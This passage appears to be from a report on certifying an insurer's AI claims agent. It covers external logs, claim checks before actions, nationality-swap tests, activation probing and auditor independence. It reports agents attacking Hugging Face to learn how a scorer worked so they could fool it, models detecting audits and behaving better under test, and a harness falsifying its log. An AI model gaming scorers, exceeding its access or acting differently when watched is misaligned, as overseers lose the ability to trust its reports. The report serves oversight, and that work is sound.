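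That shortcut is unsafe after a change of architecture or training method. Recurrent depth, a new grader with access to traces or a large amount of model-generated data could alter what the agent needs to write down, and the old test cases may not reveal it. Such a change should void the certificate and require a full assessment, including a new measurement of no-trace capability. But the insurer may never hear of the change. People outside OpenAI argued for weeks about whether Astra's design had changed in a way that mattered. The certifier could require the provider to promise by contract to announce these changes. If the provider refuses, the certifier should treat every new version as if its architecture had changed.

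A measured fall in legibility should have the same effect, even if nobody knows the cause. But measuring legibility is not enough, because a readable trace can still contain less information. Astra's traces became shorter, and a short trace in plain English may leave out more than a long one written in fragments. The certifier should also track the share of known breaches that its reader catches.

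A retest after an update needs enough cases to detect a decline. Suppose the reader caught 70% of 100 known breaches when the certificate was issued, and the certifier tests 100 more after an update. A standard comparison at the 95% level will detect a fall in the true catch rate to 50% about 83% of the time, but a fall to 60% less than a third of the time. Several small declines could therefore pass unnoticed if the certifier compared each version only with the one before. The certifier should compare every version with the figure in the original certificate, and recalculate the bound on breaches from the new figure.

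The certificate should also have an end date, because a provider may make an unannounced change that the tests miss. Six months would match the EU code's normal interval for new reports on a developer's most capable models. It is also about the time between OpenAI's reassuring results on controllability and the release of Astra.

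## Checks that do not depend on the system's own account

Even a certificate that lapses at the right time can rest on text that the agent wrote about itself. The certifier can reduce this dependence by collecting evidence from sources the agent does not control, such as the document server, the payment system or a second run on an altered claim. For the insurer, the second run is the most useful because it shows directly whether nationality changes decisions, and the certifier can do it without the model provider's help.

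### Action logs kept outside the agent

Whether an action log is independent depends on the software that writes it, usually the harness, which passes messages between the model and its tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file, which malicious tools can overwrite. In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues looked at 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

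Researchers made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't written. The harness protected its log with a chain of hashes, which still verified in all 28 runs because the log was already false when it was hashed.

One check uses a second log, in which separate software records every message to and from the model, every process the agent starts and every file it changes. Comparing this log with the harness's own log reveals omitted and invented entries. In a test whose rules its developers had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed an unplanted fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, which had left tool calls out of its own log in 19 of 28 runs.

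The second log took up about 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage for an insurer, whose claim files contain medical reports and bank details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers, but also notes that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST wants logs that agents cannot tamper with.

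The method fails if one company controls both logs and rewrites both. Dai and colleagues could rule this out for their own test because the model's provider had kept matching copies of all 708 calls. An insurer could have its cloud company keep the second log. It is less clear how well the comparison would work on insurance claims, since the tests used programming tasks that lasted at most seven minutes.

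Even a good log can settle only a precisely worded claim. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask the company and the auditor to agree on four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The insurer might state that its agent opened no passport copies in March. One authenticated entry in the document server's log showing that the agent opened a copy that month would contradict this. To support the claim, the certifier would need evidence that every route to the passports goes through that server and that its log for March is complete. If the records neither contradict nor support the claim, it is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

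Zhao and colleagues prove, in a simple model, that a company's own records cannot support a claim that every action complied. The company could omit a violation, and its records would be identical to those of a company that had committed none.

For the insurer, an outside log tests whether the record is complete and can reveal where a trace misdescribes what the agent did. With a commercial model, the log would capture only the summary or encrypted reasoning that the provider sends. It also cannot show whether nationality affected a decision.

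### Checking an agent's claims before it acts

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a check that takes place before an action has any effect.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a payment, and fills in a form with its purpose, the tool, the record involved, the expected effect and the policy rule it relies on.
2. A server compares these entries with facts it holds independently, such as the user's request, the current policy and the contents of the proposed action.
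3. A contradiction blocks the action. Uncertainty, missing evidence or high risk sends it to a person. The action goes ahead only if everything matches and the ordinary permissions also allow it.

For an amount of money, the rule is

amount in the payment order ≤ amount the agent declares ≤ amount authorised.

If the agent declares a payment of up to €4,000 but the order is for €4,200, the server blocks the order. This check does not use the agent's prose, so a persuasive justification makes no difference.

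Zhu and Wang tested the design on scenarios they wrote and compared it with weaker checks. In 96 scenarios, the form contradicted the facts and the correct response was for the server to refuse. In a second test, 48 such cases could reach a system that prepared draft actions.

| What the server checked | Contradictions allowed, of 96 | Contradictions that reached the draft stage, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
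| Only that the agent gave some justification | 60 | 48 |
| Only that the form was complete and well formed | 55 | 44 |
| The form against the proposed action | 35 | 28 |
| The form against all the server's facts | 0 | 0 |

The comparison supports checking claims against independent facts, since requiring a well-formed explanation kept out very little. The zeros are weaker evidence because the expected answers came from the same rules that the software applies. They show that the software follows its rules, but not that those rules would catch real misconduct. No action went beyond a draft. Both researchers disclose a potential conflict of interest, their affiliation with Accentrust, a company that maintains related software.

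Four hosted models also tried to fill in the form. The first attempt led to the intended outcome in 71 of 96 cases. One model that often failed to produce a valid form accounted for 17 of the other 25 cases, and failures of the hosting service accounted for the remaining eight. When the models received feedback and tried again, the number of intended outcomes fell to 66. None of the attempts that the server should have blocked got through.

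The comparison took less than a millisecond in most cases. The main cost is keeping the server's facts correct and up to date, and paying people to review uncertain cases. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) describes a related design for written decisions, in which software rejects any AI-drafted claim unless it links to approved evidence or is labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. The paper gives worked examples but no experiment.

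Both designs would help an insurer catch a refusal that cites a clause the policy does not contain. They would miss an agent that cites a real clause but applies it strictly only to foreigners, because every entry on the form would be true.

### Repeat runs in which only nationality changes

The swap test described earlier does detect that agent. How many claims the test needs depends on how consistent the agent is.

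Let b be the share of claims that the agent refuses only under nationality B, and c the share it refuses only under nationality A. The difference between the refusal rates is b − c. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% level, the number of claims needed is about

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

In the earlier example the agent refuses 10% of claims under A and 13% under B, so b − c is 3 percentage points.

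| How consistent the agent is | b | c | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions change only because of nationality | 3% | 0% | 260 |
| Some decisions also change by chance | 6% | 3% | 780 |
| The two decisions on a claim are unrelated | 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,780 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier figure of about 1,800, which did not account for the pairing. To find out which row applies, the certifier can first run some unaltered claims twice. If 6% of the decisions differ, the middle row is a reasonable guide. The test then takes 1,560 runs, about as many decisions as the insurer's agent makes in ten days. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a test of similar size, with 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that have the same financial details but names associated with different races. To test ten nationalities and correct for the greater risk of a false alarm, the insurer's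 certifier needs about 1,330 claims for each.

A certificate should state how large a difference the test has ruled out, not just that the test found none. If the certifier runs 3,000 pairs on this moderately consistent agent and the refusal rates are equal, the 95% margin is about 0.9 percentage points either way. Reading 3,000 traces with a reader that caught 40% of breaches gave a bound of 5% for the same group. The swap test is therefore much more informative, and it doesn't require trusting anything the agent wrote. If 3,000 people of that nationality make claims each year, a difference of 0.9 points could still mean about 26 wrongful refusals.

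Equal refusal rates can also hide effects that cancel out. An agent might refuse more theft claims from one nationality but fewer water damage claims. The certifier can check for this by comparing how often decisions change when it swaps the nationality with how often they change when it resubmits the same claim unaltered. Claims that the agent consistently refuses under only one nationality are also useful for testing the trace reader, because they are real breaches and the certifier did not have to write their traces.

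The choice of cue affects the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias varied with the cue. Names are especially awkward cues because, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) explains, they rarely point to a single attribute. A surname may suggest a religion or a social class as well as a country. The certifier should test the nationality box, the passport copy and the name separately before changing them together.

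Models may also notice that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 differences they had planned to test remained significant after correction for multiple testing. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and when they compared two otherwise identical applications, they declared a tie whether the difference was race or a hobby. Their preference for whichever candidate came first was as large as any demographic effect in the study. The insurer's certifier should therefore always send the agent the two versions of a claim separately, mixed in with ordinary claims.

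The swap test covers only the factors that somebody thinks to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes software that looks for factors that shift a model's decisions but do not appear in its trace. On loans, university admissions and one other task, the software found known biases such as gender and race, and new ones such as how fluently or formally the applicant wrote. Every model in the study responded to factors it did not mention. The paper treats each finding as a candidate for further investigation, since a lender may have a good reason to consider some of these factors. For the insurer, fluency would be worth testing next, because an agent that penalises clumsy English may disadvantage foreign claimants without considering nationality.

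### Reading activations and proving which model ran

A model's activations can reveal information that it does not write down. Researchers usually look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept, such as nationality. But any agent that reads a claim form will probably represent the claimant's nationality, so finding the pattern does not show that it influenced the decision. To test that, the certifier also has to suppress the pattern, rerun the claim and see whether the decision changes.

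Anthropic has done something similar with awareness of being tested. When it suppressed the related patterns in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, according to Apollo Research, which suggests that the patterns affected behaviour. The amount of unspoken awareness researchers find may depend on the method. The study of Mythos Preview mentioned earlier found a rate of 6.5%, while a newer technique that turns activations into written explanations showed signs of it 16% of the time. Different test conditions may account for some of the gap, but certifiers have no agreed standard for deciding which method to trust.

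The link from activations to behaviour can also be weak. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical test in which researchers detected information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its output. For now, activations are best for investigating a suspicion. They can help test whether a trace gives the real reasons, and whether training has removed a topic from the text but not from the computation. Examining them requires scarce expertise and either the provider's cooperation or downloadable weights.

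Cryptography can help a certifier check that the model it tested is the one now handling claims. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that a particular answer came from them. The proof identifies the model but doesn't show why it gave that answer, and producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some cryptographic schemes for certifying a model's properties can approve a model that behaves differently outside the audit.

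A check that takes fewer resources is to send the live system the same questions at regular intervals and look for changes in its pattern of answers. Brundage and colleagues mention a tool, stampr-AI, that monitors public interfaces for changes in such "model fingerprints". A certifier could do this without the provider's permission but might miss a small update.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

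Each of these tests leaves the auditor some discretion, for instance over which cue to use or how many claims to run. An auditor that depends on the insurer for future work has a reason to choose the easier test. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate when they were assigned to factories and paid from a central pool. AI evaluators are generally funded by philanthropy and by the companies they examine.

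Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by liability insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Liability insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. In this report's example, the applicant is itself an insurer, so that role might go to its reinsurer (the company that insures it against large losses) if the reinsurance contract covers discrimination claims.

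They also want rules to protect auditors' independence. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and should not depend heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and people who move between auditors and AI companies should observe a waiting period. Strict rules could exclude much of the small pool of experts, so recent employees might contribute to narrow technical work without leading the audit.

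California is starting to regulate who may do this work. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. CIO Dive reports that the governor has signed it along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. The registry would weaken the industry's objection that no certified auditors exist. It does not determine who pays, a question The Next Web also raises about METR's investigation at OpenAI.

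### Surprise tests, samples and internal auditors

An independent auditor can still get a misleading result if the company knows when it is being audited. The certifier could have people submit invented claims through the insurer's website on secret dates, and run the same claims through the agent in its own test. If repeat runs normally give different decisions on 6% of claims, about 12 of 200 should differ between the live system and the test. If 30 differ, the live agent probably either isn't the one the certifier tested or behaves differently in live use. The insurer would have to agree in advance to receive invented claims, though not to the dates, and someone would have to produce convincing documents and cancel any payments.

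For past decisions, the certifier should draw its own sample from the claims register. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a conclusion against it, as financial auditors already do. Without that rule, an insurer could gain by withholding the traces it expects to fail.

An internal audit department can do much of the routine work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a unit that reports directly to the board and may examine any part of the company. This gives it deeper access than most outsiders have, and it can work throughout the year. The paper notes that the EU code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and an internal audit department could fill that role.

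They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. According to the figures they cite, a new major model comes out roughly every 110 days. Illinois requires annual audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, so three new models could appear between one audit and the next. An internal team could repeat the swap test after each update.

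However, internal auditors work for the company they examine, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. In the terms of the ISO/IEC standard, internal audit supports the insurer's declaration, but a certificate still requires an outsider. The internal auditors and the certifier can share the work. If the auditors test 1,000 claims a month and the certifier secretly repeats 50 of those tests, the certifier can check whether the auditors report their results honestly at a fraction of the cost of testing all 1,000.

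### Four levels of assurance

An audit of a model's developer can provide evidence that the insurer cannot, particularly about training. Brundage and colleagues, led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how far to trust such an audit. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates reflect what they expected in January 2026.

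| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries, traces, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of training logs, interviews | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
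| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; proof of what the hardware ran, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

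They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor reads traces but largely relies on the company's account of how it trained the model, so a promise that no grader ever saw the traces would remain untested. At AAL-2, the auditor could look for evidence of grading in samples of the training logs, though a mistake might lie outside the samples. The insurer can't order such an audit of its supplier, but it could prefer a supplier that has had one.

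A developer audit at any level does not show that the insurer's agent treats claimants fairly, because the insurer writes its own instructions and connects its own data. Either could introduce discrimination, even when the underlying model is well audited.

### Verifying a use without opening the model

Konrad and colleagues argue that permission to deploy an AI system should depend on verifying it for a specific use, without requiring an explanation of how the model works first. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the demand that deployment decisions rest on insight into the model's mechanism.

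One argument for certifying an AI system by its performance in a defined role is that AI abilities vary sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved the work on many tasks, but on one complex problem consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who did not. Approving a model for general use would overlook such differences. Another argument is that societies already rely on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Surgeons do not have to explain how their own minds work. They pass examinations and work within a defined role, colleagues monitor their results, patients can sue, and a board can withdraw their licence.

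They turn this into six requirements. Most use must fall within the approved domain, someone must be able to check the outputs, and monitoring must continue after release. A named party must be responsible, people must be able to appeal, and there must be rules for withdrawing permission. Each requirement gets a score vᵢ of 1 if the company documents it adequately and 0 if it does not, and the overall score is

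min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

An insurer that tests its agent thoroughly but gives claimants no way to appeal gets 0, because good testing cannot make up for the missing appeal.

The comparison with surgeons is limited because a provider can replace a model overnight with a different one under the same name, which a hospital cannot do with a surgeon. A licence also depends on monitoring that may never happen. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective study of performance after release. A score of 1 shows only that a procedure exists on paper, whether or not it works.

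Apollo Research provides the strongest reason to examine a model's internals anyway. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its behaviour under test is poor evidence about rare and dangerous conduct elsewhere. Konrad and colleagues accept activations as one source of evidence, so the practical disagreement is about how much a certifier can learn from behaviour alone. It may learn very little about the risk of a covert attack on a developer's servers, because nobody can stage thousands of realistic attempts. But it can test the claims agent on the exact decision being certified as often as it likes, in conditions that closely resemble ordinary work, so use-specific verification is the better basis for the insurer's certificate.

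### Reading traces for leads

Traces can still help an investigator decide where to look, and the investigator can then use other evidence to check whether the lead was right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected, alongside tool calls and their results.

METR worked this way at OpenAI. The action records showed that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks, and their raw reasoning and messages suggested that they attacked the company mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. An investigator would have struggled to work this out from a list of commands alone. According to Fortune, OpenAI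 now examines both its agents' reasoning and their tool use more closely.

The insurer's certifier could search the traces for remarks about foreign addresses, translated documents or unfamiliar banks, and then swap each of these details in a few hundred claims. If the decisions change, the certifier has found a fault it might never have thought to test for. If they don't, the remarks were probably harmless. The certifier would still need to run the nationality test even if it found no such remarks. In the licensing statement described earlier, the swap test would be the evidence for the finding about nationality, and the traces would be included only as the source of further questions.

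The table matches the checks to the five links between model and certificate. It omits independent appointment and payment because they do not test any link, though they make the results of every other check easier to believe.

| Check | Record is complete and intact | Trace gives the real reasons | Reader would spot a breach | Grading has not changed the trace | Trace describes today's version |
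|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log outside the agent | Yes, for what passes the recorder | Only statements about actions | No | No | No |
| Server check before each action | No | Only facts the server holds | No | No | No |
| Swap test | No | Yes, for each factor tested | Supplies real breaches as test cases | Partly, if traces admit less after an update | Yes, if repeated after each update |
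| Activations | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Cryptographic proof or fingerprint | No | No | No | No | Only the model's identity |
| Sample drawn by the certifier | Yes, against selective disclosure | No | No | No | No |
| Surprise claims in the live system | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Internal audit at the insurer | Partly | Partly, through swap tests | Partly | No | Yes, between outside audits |
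| Developer audit at AAL-2 or above | Partly | Partly | No | Partly, through training logs | Partly |
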